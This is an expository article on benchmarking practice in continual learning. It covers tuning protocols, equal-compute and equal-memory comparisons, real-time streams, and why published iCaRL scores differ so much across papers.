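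A larger tuning budget did not always solve the problem. In Jelly Bean World, an endless grid of items to collect, the rewards for some items switched between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. Tuning on 20% of the lifetime let DQN experience both versions of the rewards once, but it did better than the comparison agent only at first and worse over the whole run. SAC, another agent, controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of an experiment and run for the second. With settings tuned on 1% of the experiment, which included only walking, the agent learned to walk faster than with the default settings but then learned almost nothing about running.

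Mesbahi and colleagues also varied k from 1 to 100 in the catching and balancing tasks, and performance improved as the tuning period grew. In the catching game, the search selected a learning rate of 0.001 when k was 1 and 0.0001 when k was 100. The higher rate from the short tuning period is the same mistake as in the shop camera example, where tuning on January's photographs gave a rate that was too high for the year.

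The restriction also changed which methods looked useful. Several additions designed to preserve a network's ability to learn, such as keeping its parameters near their starting values or rescaling the signals within each layer, improved the basic agent under 1% tuning. Researchers had mostly tested such additions with lifetime tuning, where a careful choice of settings can provide some of the same benefit. In a 2025 position paper, the group called lifetime tuning incompatible with continual reinforcement learning.

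Training time partly explains the contrast with the image experiments. In Lee and colleagues' streams, the first task made up 5% to 20% of all the tasks, and the network trained on it fully. An agent with a 1% budget stops while it is still learning, so the search favors settings that make the agent learn quickly.

### Has practice changed?

Some researchers have adopted these rules, but recent papers share no common practice. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) explicitly followed the two-phase protocol in *Learning with Unlearning*, a paper on networks that learn new tasks and delete old data on request. They chose settings on half of the classes, used them unchanged on the other half, and averaged over three task orders.

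Six months earlier, two of the same researchers had used the term "two-phase protocol" more loosely. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) described their tuning as aligned with the protocol's principles, but they chose settings on the first task of the stream and then fixed them. This avoids using future data, and Lee and colleagues recommend it, but it does not test whether settings carry over to another dataset, which is the purpose of the two phases. Their comparison also included elastic weight consolidation, whose penalty cannot be tuned on a first task.

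Others still choose settings using detailed knowledge of the stream. *CARES* (October 2026), which presents a method for choosing which examples to store, lists the settings behind its best results. These include a learning rate and other values selected separately for balanced streams, imbalanced streams and streams with wrong labels. On both datasets, the learning rate was 0.03 for balanced streams and 0.05 for streams with wrong labels. To choose between these rates, a shop would have to know in advance how accurately its staff would label photographs.

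A paper can also benefit from hindsight in earlier work. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (2025) searched widely over the main settings of its own method and of rival methods, and for the remaining settings used values that earlier work had found optimal. If earlier researchers found those values by running the whole of the same benchmark, the new results benefit from that search.

Some studies use fixed settings instead of searching for the best ones. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical language tasks, keeps the learning rate, batch size and number of passes the same for all methods that use a given network. In their study of trainable depth, Iordache and colleagues used a penalty weight of 5,000 for elastic weight consolidation on every dataset. Fixed values stop researchers from tuning each method to the stream, but they suit some methods better than others. In Lee and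 colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the same default learning rate lowered iCaRL's score by 43 points and Dark Experience Replay's by 10.

The written instructions of an agent built on a language model are a kind of setting, and they can store far more about the tuning tasks than a learning rate can. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GEPA kept adding lessons about particular tasks to its agent's instructions, which grew from 103 lines to 195 in the second phase.

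These papers are too few to establish how common each practice is. Donghi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many researchers still selected settings by making repeated passes over the full sequence of tasks, which agrees with Cha and Cho's earlier finding.

### Choosing the tuning data

A separate tuning dataset moves the problem to the choice of that dataset. The scores that Cha and Cho publish make it possible to check how much the choice matters, because they tested the same methods on the same classes with settings from two different sources. These are final accuracies over ten tasks, in per cent:

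| Test classes | EASE, tuned on birds | EASE, tuned on ImageNet-R | RanPAC, tuned on birds | RanPAC, tuned on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet-R classes | 63.4 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| New bird classes | 85.9 | 79.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

On the ImageNet-R classes, EASE came last of six methods with settings tuned on the birds and second with settings tuned on other ImageNet-R classes. Both results follow the two-phase protocol, so researchers could make EASE look good or bad through their choice of tuning data.

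Across the six methods with pretrained networks, settings tuned on the same collection as the test classes gave higher final accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons, though often by less than a percentage point. For networks trained from scratch, they did so in only 18 of 32. With six tasks, settings tuned on CIFAR-100 gave higher accuracy than settings tuned on ImageNet for all eight methods with complete scores, even when the test classes came from ImageNet. WA, for example, reached 61.5% on ImageNet classes with the CIFAR-100 settings and 55.7% with the ImageNet settings.

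The small number of random draws may again be the cause. If the 30 draws on CIFAR-100 happened to include a generally good combination and the 30 on ImageNet did not, the luck of the search would matter more than how similar the datasets are. Repeating the search with new draws would show the size of this effect, but would add 150 runs for each method and stream.

The shop's developers could tune on last year's photographs from the same shop, on photographs from another branch, or on a public collection of packaged goods. Last year's photographs are the natural choice if the shop will keep selling the same kinds of product, but a poor one if it is about to open a clothing department. The developers also have to guess how many updates the camera will get, because the two-phase protocol gives both phases the same number of tasks. Cha and Cho acknowledge that they did not test streams whose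 shape is unpredictable, and they consider a completely unpredictable test too harsh.

Researchers who don't know what data will come next could tune on several datasets and report every result. On the new ImageNet-R classes, changing the tuning data changed RanPAC's score by 0.3 points and EASE's by 15. Given these results, a company that doesn't know what it will sell next year would have good reason to prefer RanPAC, even though EASE's better score is only 2.4 points lower than RanPAC's. Researchers would also need new test classes from time to time, because once everyone knows the scores on the second half of a dataset, they will start to design their methods around it.

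## Can methods with different costs be compared?

A company choosing between two well-tuned learners also has to know how much memory and training time each one needs. As Mundt and colleagues noted, a learner can avoid forgetting by storing nearly all its old data or keeping a separate network for each task. It can also gain accuracy by training for longer. With no limit on training time, the shop camera's developers could train on March's photographs until May, but customers would be using February's version in the meantime.

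An accuracy score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a better algorithm from a larger budget. To separate the two, several groups have given every method the same budget. Their results depend on which resource they limited and how they counted each method's use of it.

### Equal computing

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, gave every method the same amount of computing at each step of a stream and let all of them store every image. They used three streams, each with 20 steps:

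- In the shuffled stream, the learner starts with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes in storage. Another 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes then arrive in random order, 60,000 per step.
- The class-by-class stream has the same images, but the new classes arrive in groups.
- The landmarks stream has 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, in the order in which people uploaded them. The learner starts with nothing in storage.

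On the two ImageNet streams, the budget was 400 training iterations per step, with 1,500 images in each iteration, or 600,000 images in total. By step 5, the learner has 1.2 million old images and 5 × 60,000 new ones in storage, so it can train on this fraction of them:

400 × 1,500 / (1,200,000 + 5 × 60,000) = 600,000 / 1,500,000 = 0.4

This is 0.4 of an epoch, or full pass over the data, and it falls to a quarter of an epoch by the last step. The learner may store all the data, but the budget is too small to revisit all of it. The budget on the landmarks stream was 100 iterations per step.

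The baseline was plain replay, which fills each batch with a random sample of the stored images, usually balanced by class. Methods that needed more computing per iteration got fewer iterations. Each iteration has a forward pass, which computes the network's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Prabhu and colleagues assume that the backward pass takes twice as much computing as the forward pass, so a forward pass takes a third of an iteration's computing.

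Compute-intensive sampling methods examine three candidate images for every one they train on. The three forward passes take as much computation as a full iteration, which doubles the total, so these methods got 200 iterations. Distillation also runs the old network forward on every batch. By the same rule, a distillation iteration should count as 4/3 of a replay iteration, which would allow 300 iterations. Prabhu and colleagues allowed only 267 because they counted distillation's forward pass as half an iteration.

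Plain replay still beat distillation on all three streams. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the 20 steps:

| Stream | Plain replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Class by class | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks | 35.7 | 26.4 |

Overcounting distillation's compute could account for some or all of the one-point gaps on the ImageNet streams. It is very unlikely to explain the landmarks result, where the correct count would have given distillation 75 iterations instead of 67. The landmarks stream had no validation set, so the researchers reused their ImageNet settings, which may have suited replay better than distillation.

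Prabhu and colleagues also varied the budget on the landmarks stream. Distillation finished 11.41 points behind replay with 40 iterations per step and 3.85 points behind with 400, which is good evidence that the shortage of computing caused much of the gap. Replay stayed ahead in further tests with up to 1,200 iterations and in tests that divided the stream into 50 or 200 steps with the same total computing.

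Sampling methods that take more compute also did worse than random sampling. The best of them groups stored images into clusters to get a varied batch, but the benefit did not make up for halving the number of iterations.

### The effect of unlimited storage

The study also tested methods that correct the network's final layer, such as BiC and WA. These add almost no computation, so they received all 400 iterations, but none consistently beat replay. Extra computation cannot explain that result, which is more likely due to the storage rule. Such corrections help mainly when a batch contains many new images and few old ones, which happens when the buffer is small. A learner that stores everything and samples equally from every class has little imbalance to correct.

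The study therefore changed two conditions of the usual benchmark at once, by limiting computing and removing the limit on storage. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, varied storage without capping computing. (Two of them, Cha and Kyunghyun Cho, also designed the two-phase tuning protocol.) The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, in per cent, by the share of earlier data in storage:

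| Method | 4% | 16% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| WA | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 64.0 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |

Plain replay was the worst of the seven existing methods in the study when 4% of the data was stored. When 80% was stored, it was second only to FOSTER, which took four to five times as long to train, although several methods' scores were nearly tied. Ample storage alone therefore removes most of the advantage of the more elaborate methods, even when computing is unlimited. It also lets old images dominate the training data, so the network forgets less but learns new classes less well.

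Prabhu and colleagues justify assuming ample storage by pointing to its low price. Google charged about 2 cents a month to store a gigabyte, so storing the CLEAR benchmark, a set of dated photographs, would cost a few cents a month, while running a continual-learning method on it would cost about $100. The difference is smaller for their own experiments. They estimate that storing their ImageNet data costs $10 a month and a run costs $35, so storage would become the larger expense in the fourth month. Whether storage or computation is scarcer depends on how long a company keeps its data and how often it retrains.

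### Counting memory in bytes

Methods limited to the same number of stored images can still use different amounts of memory, because images are only one of the things they store. For example, a limit of 2,000 images per method doesn't count the extra networks that Dynamically Expandable Representation keeps, one for every task.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, convert networks into images. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the network had 463,504 parameters of four bytes each. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, each taking one byte. The number of images that fit in the space of one network is therefore:

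463,504 × 4 / (3 × 32 × 32) = 1,854,016 / 3,072 ≈ 603

After ten tasks, Dynamically Expandable Representation stores nine more networks than iCaRL, and those nine take up as much memory as about 5,400 images. When Zhou and colleagues used that much extra memory to store images for iCaRL, its average accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

They tested methods at budgets ranging from 7.6 MB, enough for one network and 2,000 images, to 23.5 MB, enough for ten networks and 2,000 images. They published accuracy per megabyte at both ends of the range, and multiplying by the number of megabytes gives these approximate accuracies in per cent:

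| Method | 7.6 MB | 23.5 MB |
|---|---|---|
| WA | 65 | 69 |
| iCaRL | 63 | 71 |
| Plain replay | 59 | 70 |
| MEMO | 55 | 72 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 54 | 70 |

MEMO, which Zhou and colleagues designed, saves memory by sharing the network's early layers between tasks and adding only new late layers. It ranks fourth at the small memory budget and first at the large one, while WA falls from first to last. The large advantage that Dynamically Expandable Representation had in its original paper disappears when the methods are given equal memory.

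Methods given equal memory can still differ in architecture and computation. To fit ten networks into 7.6 MB, Zhou and colleagues had to use much smaller networks for the two expanding methods, so the first column also compares different architectures. At the larger budget, iCaRL trains on more than 7,000 stored images instead of 2,000, which takes more computation.

The number of stored images that take as much memory as one network also depends on the dataset. ImageNet photographs are far larger than CIFAR images, so a ResNet-18 takes as much memory as only 297 of them. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) calculates that a buffer of 20,000 ImageNet photographs takes about 3,011 MB. This is the size of about 67 networks, so a few extra networks matter much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

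Methods that store no images still use memory. Elastic weight consolidation stores the old value and the importance of every parameter. For the network in the CIFAR-100 experiments, those numbers would take up as much space as about 1,200 images.

A method can also save memory by doing more computation. *CRAM* (2025) stores compressed codes instead of video frames. Decompressing and updating the codes takes computation, and the codes can gradually lose accuracy as the compressor changes. One version avoids both problems by training the compressor first and then freezing it, but this requires suitable data in advance.

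When methods are given equal amounts of one resource, a method can still gain an advantage by using more of another. *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling* (Seo, Koh and Choi, 2025) proposes limiting both computation and storage. It counts all the arithmetic operations in training and all the bytes stored, including old models and saved outputs. By contrast, Li and colleagues left the main network out of their memory budget in LibContinual.

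### When the stream does not wait

In the experiments so far, the next data arrive only after the learner has finished training. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the study by Prabhu and colleagues, removed this pause. It used CLOC, a stream of 39 million dated photographs, and the network had to predict which of 712 regions each photograph was taken in.

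At each step, 128 photographs arrive and the current network predicts their locations. The correct locations then become available for training. The researchers set the speed of the stream so that plain replay, which trains on the 128 new photographs and 128 stored ones, finishes just in time for the next batch. A method that takes k times as much computing finishes k steps later and misses the k − 1 batches in between. Until then, the old version of the network keeps making predictions. For example, a method that takes three times as much computing trains on the first batch, misses the second and third, and trains again on the fourth.

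The score is the share of photographs that the network located correctly when they arrived, including those it never trained on. The table gives this accuracy in per cent for two buffer sizes:

| Method | Cost relative to replay | 10,000 stored | 40,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| LwF (distillation) | 4/3 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk (regularisation) | 2 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
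| MIR (selects which stored images to replay) | 5/2 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS (trains three copies of the network) | 3 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| GSS (selects which images to store) | 6 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

Accuracy falls as cost rises, almost without exception, and the methods rank in the same order with both buffer sizes. Replay with 10,000 stored photographs is even more accurate than the four most expensive methods with 40,000.

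A company could, however, buy faster hardware so that a slow method misses no data. Ghunaim and colleagues tested this by slowing the stream to match each method, and RWalk then beat plain replay. But plain replay was now idle half the time, and when they let it use that time for extra training steps, it beat RWalk by a wide margin. The ranking of the two methods thus depends on whether the faster one may use its spare time for training. With equal computation, replay also beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5.

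In another test, they made replay skip as many batches as each competing method and use the extra time to train longer on the rest. Replay still did better than all of them. The slower methods therefore did worse partly because they missed data and partly because, on this stream, their extra calculations were less useful than additional ordinary training.

The score measures how well a network keeps up with the latest photographs, not whether it can still locate old ones. A company that needs its camera to recognise discontinued products would also have to test it on those. The researchers also set the speed of the stream so that replay never misses a batch, which favours replay.

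### Newer tests and pretrained networks

*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) reports a real-time test in which replay could not keep up either. The test allowed enough computation between batches for three, two or one forward passes. Replay needs the equivalent of six, because it trains on a batch of new images and a batch of stored ones, so it could train on only every second, third or sixth batch. The test used only networks pretrained on ImageNet.

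The table gives percentage accuracy on arriving images at the highest and lowest budgets. Seo and colleagues' method, aL-SAR, saves computation by freezing layers when they would learn little from a batch.

| Method | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-10, low | CLEAR-10, high | CLEAR-10, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 64.4 | 54.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| ER-ACE | 61.0 | 52.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| aL-SAR | 61.6 | 55.7 | 84.7 | 80.6 |
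| DuoCL | 64.8 | 64.3 | 92.7 | 92.6 |

As in the 2023 results, the most resource-intensive methods in the study, including GSS and MIR, did much worse than replay. But replay no longer beats every other method. ER-ACE, which uses the same resources, beats it on CLEAR-10 at both budgets. On CLEAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, ER-ACE leads by 10.5 points at the low budget. On both datasets in the table, aL-SAR loses to replay at the high budget but beats it at the low one.

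DuoCL's scores hardly change with the budget because its classifier needs almost no computing. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, which it has to compute anyway to make a prediction. DuoCL then updates two running totals:

G ← G + FᵀF and C ← C + FᵀY

Here F contains the features of the new images and Y their labels. G records how the features vary together, and C is the sum of the features for each class. From time to time, DuoCL computes a new classifier, W, directly from the totals:

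W = (G + λI)⁻¹C

The identity matrix I and the small number λ keep the solution stable. If the network is frozen, the order of the images makes no difference, because G and C are sums. The classifier is the same as if it had been trained on all the images at once, so it forgets nothing. Updating G and C takes about 1% of the lowest budget. DuoCL uses the rest to occasionally train the network itself, and then adjusts G and C to fit the new features.

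With a large pretrained network, the frozen version alone is far more accurate than replay. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a limit of 500 stored images, replay reached a final accuracy of 44.9%, the frozen version 85.6% and full DuoCL 87.8%. The gap may reflect the difficulty of training a large network on a short budget as much as any weakness of replay. The comparison doesn't include replay that trains only the final layer of the same frozen network, which would help to separate these two causes.

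Prabhu and colleagues had already found signs of this in 2023. On the landmarks stream, they trained only the final layer, with three times as many iterations because each one takes less compute. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, this scored 23.73 points lower than training the whole network. With a stronger network that had also been pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, the gap was 9.45 points. Training only the final layer of the stronger network also beat training all of the weaker one, by an average of 8.08 points.

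The better the starting network, the less a company gains by spending its budget on retraining it. But these comparisons all leave out the cost of pretraining. Leaving it out is reasonable for a company that downloads a free network, but not for one that has to train its own because no public network suits its data.

Freezing too much can also lower accuracy. When Arockiaraj and colleagues added noise or changed the contrast of CIFAR images partway through a stream, DuoCL was up to 4 points more accurate than the frozen version. But on a set of sketches, training the larger of two networks lowered final accuracy from 59.1% to 58.0%.

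### Data that a company may not keep

The replay result of Prabhu and colleagues depends on the learner having access to all past data, which privacy law or company policy may forbid. They reply that the usual small buffer doesn't protect privacy either, because the algorithm chooses which images to keep, whereas the law determines which ones the company must delete. They add that deleting the images is not enough, since researchers have reconstructed many training images from a trained network alone.

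The first reply is a good criticism of the standard benchmark. A shop that must delete customers' photographs after 90 days may keep any number of them until then. Neither a 2,000-image buffer nor unlimited storage represents this rule. A better test would give every image an expiry date. Replay could then use all recent data, but it could not rehearse products that last appeared more than 90 days earlier.

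The second reply shows that deletion may not be enough, but the shop still has to delete the photographs. The 2023 results are of little use to such a shop, because the winning method would be illegal and the study did not test the others without stored data.

Keeping only sums, as methods like the frozen version of DuoCL do, does not always solve the problem, because if a class has had just one image, its column in C is exactly that image's features. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a company may legally keep such sums. The sums also take up memory, and *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed amount of memory between having more features and recording more precisely how they vary together.

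### Reporting a curve instead of a point

Each budget reflects a particular application. The 2023 study describes a company with cheap storage and expensive computing, a 2,000-image buffer suits a small device, and the real-time test suits a service that cannot pause. Researchers could avoid choosing one budget by testing each method at many and publishing the whole curve of performance against budget.

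This works well when one curve is above another throughout. Replay beat distillation on the landmarks stream at every budget that Prabhu and colleagues tried, so a company whose budget is within that range can choose between them without knowing the exact amount.

If the curves cross, the company needs to know whether its budget falls before or after the crossing. In the study by Arockiaraj and colleagues, replay overtakes aL-SAR somewhere between one and two forward passes per batch on CIFAR-10, but between two and three on CLEAR-10. A company with a budget of two passes would therefore choose replay based on the CIFAR-10 results and aL-SAR based on the CLEAR-10 results. With a curve, researchers don't have to choose a single budget, but the crossing point still depends on which stream they choose.

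Curves can also reveal effects that a single budget would miss. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) tested replay on a stream of ImageNet photographs in which only 1% had labels. Replay's accuracy rose until the budget reached about 400 training steps per task and then fell, because the network began to overfit the few labelled images. The paper's own method, which also learns from unlabelled images, kept its accuracy at larger budgets. Using spare computing for more replay, which worked well for Ghunaim and colleagues, therefore helps only up to a point when labels are scarce. However, a developer could stop replay after 400 steps, so a fair curve should let methods use less than the full budget.

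Summarizing a curve as a single number again requires choosing which budgets matter. Zhou and colleagues use the area under the curve of accuracy against memory. Dividing their areas by the width of the memory range, 15.9 MB, gives an average accuracy of 67.9% for iCaRL and 67.5% for Dynamically Expandable Representation. These averages are almost equal, although iCaRL leads by nearly 10 points at the smallest budget. The average gives equal weight to every megabyte between 7.6 and 23.5, which is unlikely to match any company's needs. When Zhou and colleagues used accuracy after the last task instead of the average over tasks, the order of the two methods reversed.

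Researchers can set a target accuracy and compare the resources each method needs to reach it. Zhou et al. (2025) report in *Ferret* that, in the most favourable case, their system needed 3.7 times less memory than its rivals for the same accuracy on arriving data. A company that knows how accurate its camera has to be can use this kind of comparison more easily.

A complete set of curves would also take a lot of computing. Storage, computing and labels can each be scarce, and five levels of each would make 125 combinations. Testing seven methods three times in each combination would take 2,625 runs, before any tuning. The best settings may also change with the budget. In their experiments on language models, Cho and colleagues tuned every method with 20% of past data in storage and used the same settings for larger amounts. This saves computing and avoids tuning on each test condition, but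 a method whose best settings change with storage will look worse at the larger amounts than it would for a company that tuned it for them.

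## What published results can support

Few papers publish even one such curve. Most give a single score per method in one or two set-ups, and readers have to work out what it supports. Papers use these scores to make four kinds of claim:

- A method works in a stated set-up. Researchers have to describe the set-up, repeat the runs and report how well plain training and joint training do in it. Most of these claims hold up.
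- A method beats another in a matched experiment. Both methods need the same stream, network, class orders, budgets and tuning effort. Large leads usually hold up in similar set-ups, but a lead of a point or two may be chance.
- A method beats scores copied from other papers. Those papers' experiments have to match the new one in everything that could change a score by as much as the claimed lead. They seldom do, so only very large leads count for much.
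- A method is the best in general. It would have to win on a representative range of streams and budgets, and no method in the studies described so far has done so.

The reruns by Li and colleagues closely matched the published scores, which is good evidence that papers describe their own set-ups accurately. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable.

### One baseline in six papers

Many papers use iCaRL as a baseline, but they report very different scores for it. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, or on setups that appear similar, the published scores range from 21.5% to 71.5%.

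The table starts with the original paper and the LibContinual rerun. The other scores come from papers presenting new methods. *CIFNet* (2025) is about efficient class-incremental learning. Vahedifar and colleagues, in their paper on Shapley neuron values, freeze the parts of a network that matter most to earlier tasks. *REDAR* (2026) adjusts regularisation as the network learns, and *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) tries to store old data more compactly. A dash marks a detail to look up before using the score.

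| Source | iCaRL's score (%) | Metric and test | Stored images | Network | Training and tuning | Class orders or runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.1 | Average incremental accuracy | 2,000 | ResNet-32, not pretrained | 70 passes per task | Fixed random order |
| Li and colleagues | 63.7 | Average incremental accuracy | 2,000 | ResNet-32, not pretrained | Original paper's settings | Five random seeds |
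| *CIFNet* | 61.5 | Average incremental accuracy | – | – | – | – |
| *CIFNet* | 40.8 | Final accuracy | – | – | – | – |
| Vahedifar and colleagues | 25.4 | Final accuracy | 2,000 | ResNet-18, not pretrained | Up to 200 passes; tuned on first task | Ten runs |
| *REDAR* | 45.4 | Average accuracy; 50 classes, then ten more steps | – | – | – | – |
| *Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* | 71.5 | Final accuracy; task given at test time | 20 per class | – | – | Ten runs |

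Only the top two rows are clearly comparable, since Li and colleagues set out to copy the original set-up. The two results differ by 0.4 points. The 61.5% in *CIFNet* is also close, but a reader would have to check that the network and buffer match before treating it as a third measurement of the same result.

The two *CIFNet* scores come from one experiment and differ by almost 21 points because of the metric alone.

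*CIFNet* reports final accuracy, as do Vahedifar and colleagues, yet their scores for iCaRL are 15 points apart. Vahedifar and colleagues trained on 70% of the data, used the Adam optimiser and tuned on the first task alone, and any of these choices might have lowered iCaRL's score. Their paper gives a second score for iCaRL, 21.5%, in its table of computing costs. The two scores may differ because the paper mentions buffers of both 2,000 and 200 images.

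The last two rows report different tests that are easy to confuse. In *REDAR*, "N=10" means ten steps after the network has learned 50 classes, so each step adds five. In the condensation paper, the learner knows the task and chooses among ten classes instead of 100. That paper also reports an average accuracy of 43.4%, far below its final accuracy of 71.5%. The average is normally higher than the final score because accuracy falls as tasks accumulate, so a reader should check how the paper defines both.

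For class-incremental learning on ten equal tasks, the spread is 2.6 points in average incremental accuracy and at least 15 points in final accuracy. Papers often claim much smaller improvements. On CIFAR-100, Vahedifar and colleagues' method scores 54.7%, 1.0 point above the closest competing method that stores no images.

### When a calculation is enough

A reader can correct for a difference in metric if a paper publishes the whole accuracy matrix. Vahedifar and colleagues publish the matrix for their own method. The last row averages 54.7%, the same as the accuracy they report. Averaging the means of all ten rows gives an average incremental accuracy of 65.8%.

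With both metrics available, it is possible to compare the method with each published version of iCaRL:

| Source of iCaRL's score | Metric | iCaRL | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vahedifar and colleagues | Final | 25.4 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| *CIFNet* | Final | 40.8 | 54.7 | 13.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Average incremental | 63.7 | 65.8 | 2.1 |

Only the top row comes from a single set of experiments. The other two rows combine results from different set-ups, so they do not show the new method's true lead. However, they suggest that iCaRL performed unusually badly in the paper that reports the 29-point lead. The new method still has the advantage of storing no images.

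The matrix also casts doubt on the paper's claim that the method has "essentially no forgetting". The paper reports a backward transfer of −0.04, but the usual definition applied to its matrix gives −0.30, an average loss of 30 percentage points. Accuracy on the first task falls from 90.0% to 33.5%. The paper may use another formula, but anyone who compared its −0.04 with a figure from another paper would greatly underestimate how much the method forgets.

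Researchers who save every class's score for every test image can also compute both class-incremental and task-incremental accuracy from one run. Suppose a network gives an image of a lorry a score of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "lorry" and 0.2 for "bus", and that lorries and buses belong to the same task. The answer is wrong in the class-incremental scenario, where the network chooses among all the classes, but right in the task-incremental scenario, where it chooses only within the task. Vahedifar and colleagues adapted iCaRL to the task-incremental scenario by changing only its classification rule. Task-incremental accuracy computed this way applies to a network trained without separate outputs for each task, which might have done better with them.

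Other differences require a new experiment:

| Difference between two papers | What a reader needs to correct it |
|---|---|
| Metric, or weight given to each task | The accuracy matrix and task sizes |
| Whether the learner knows the task at test time | Every class's score for every test image |
| Unit of memory | The size of everything each method stores |
| Network, pretraining, buffer size, passes, class order or tuning | A new run |

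The choices in the last row change what the network learns, so nobody can recover the missing result from the old outputs. Adding 15 points, the gap between the two papers' iCaRL results, to every final accuracy in the Vahedifar paper would make it comparable with *CIFNet* only if set-ups affected all methods equally, as in the additive model described earlier. This adjustment would raise elastic weight consolidation from 12.9% to about 28%. But when Li and colleagues ran that method on ten tasks with the same kind of network they used for iCaRL, it reached only 11.0%, although iCaRL did about as well there as in *CIFNet*.

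### What a matched experiment adds

*SR²-LoRA* (2026), which presents a way of adapting pretrained networks, uses the same pretrained network, random seeds and class orders for every method in its main comparison. With shared class orders, no method gets an easier order than another, and small leads are easier to detect.

Suppose method A scores 62, 70 and 78 on three class orders, and method B scores 60, 68 and 76 on the same three. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, so a 2-point difference between the averages looks like noise. But A wins by exactly 2 points on every order. The general formula is

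Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Var is the variance and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two methods' scores rise and fall together. When hard orders lower both scores, the covariance is large and the difference varies little. A reader can use this only if the paper publishes the score for each order, because averages and standard deviations do not reveal the covariance.

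The 1.0-point lead in the paper by Vahedifar and colleagues separates two methods whose scores have spreads of 0.42 and 2.45 points over ten runs. If these are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the standard error of the lead is √((0.42² + 2.45²)/10), or about 0.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. If both methods used the same class orders and seeds, comparing their scores run by run might show whether the lead is real.

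The paper's headline result is a 2.88-point lead on ImageNet, based on an accuracy of 41.30%. Its table of computing requirements lists the same method at 39.42%, which would reduce the lead to 1.00 point. Readers can find such discrepancies only because the paper reports so much, and a paper with a single table might contain similar errors that nobody could detect.

Methods tested under the same conditions may still have been tuned unequally beforehand. Cha and Cho found that several methods lost their reported lead when their settings were chosen using other data.

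### What papers limit and what they leave out

Showing that a method is the best in general would require results from many kinds of set-up, but published experiments cover a narrow range. In *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) examined 77 papers from four large conferences in 2022 and 2023. They searched for titles containing words such as "continual" or "forgetting" and randomly sampled up to 20 papers from each conference.

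All but three papers limited the number of stored examples, and most stored none. More than half did not mention how much computation they used. Only five limited or tried to minimise computation, including those by Prabhu and colleagues and by Ghunaim and colleagues. Papers that compared methods' computation use often did so in an appendix.

When Rebuffi and colleagues introduced iCaRL, they required a class-incremental learner's memory and computation to stay bounded, or at least to grow very slowly, but most later papers in the sample enforced only the limit on stored data.

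The survey counts what papers discuss, so some papers that don't mention computation may still have given every method a similar amount. Practice may also have changed since 2023. Vahedifar and colleagues, for example, report arithmetic operations, training time, GPU memory and the time to classify an image. Their method needs 24% more operations than the rival it beats by 1.0 point, and a test with equal computation would show whether the lead depends on the extra operations.

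Researchers also have a good reason to keep using familiar set-ups, because new scores are then easier to compare with old ones. Mundt and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers routinely overlooked the effects of task order and of overlap between tasks for the sake of comparability. A method may win dozens of comparisons in which the buffer is small and computing isn't counted, but these wins are little help to a team with cheap storage and limited computing, for which plain replay is a strong baseline.

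### When the network has seen the classes before

Pretrained networks make it especially hard to compare old scores with new ones. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tests its method on CIFAR-100 in steps of ten classes. Its ResNet-18 is pretrained on ImageNet and frozen, and only a small added module and the classifier are trained. Vahedifar and colleagues use the same dataset, number of steps and architecture, but train their network from scratch. A table that listed only the dataset, steps and architecture would make the two experiments look alike.

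ImageNet and CIFAR-100 both contain many animals and vehicles, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have useful representations of classes that are supposed to be new in the benchmark. Larger pretraining collections may even include the test images. A network that already recognizes a shop's products is useful to the shop, but in research this prior exposure, or data contamination, makes it unclear whether a high score comes from the learning method or from the pretraining.

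High scores also leave less room to tell methods apart. Li and colleagues measured 76.2% for DualPrompt and 79.4% for MoE-Adapter4CL in their single-pass test on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-R, the same methods reached 62.8% and 86.6%, which widened the gap from about 3 points to about 24. Some of that gap may come from different pretrained networks, but the CIFAR-100 scores alone would have made the two methods look nearly equal.

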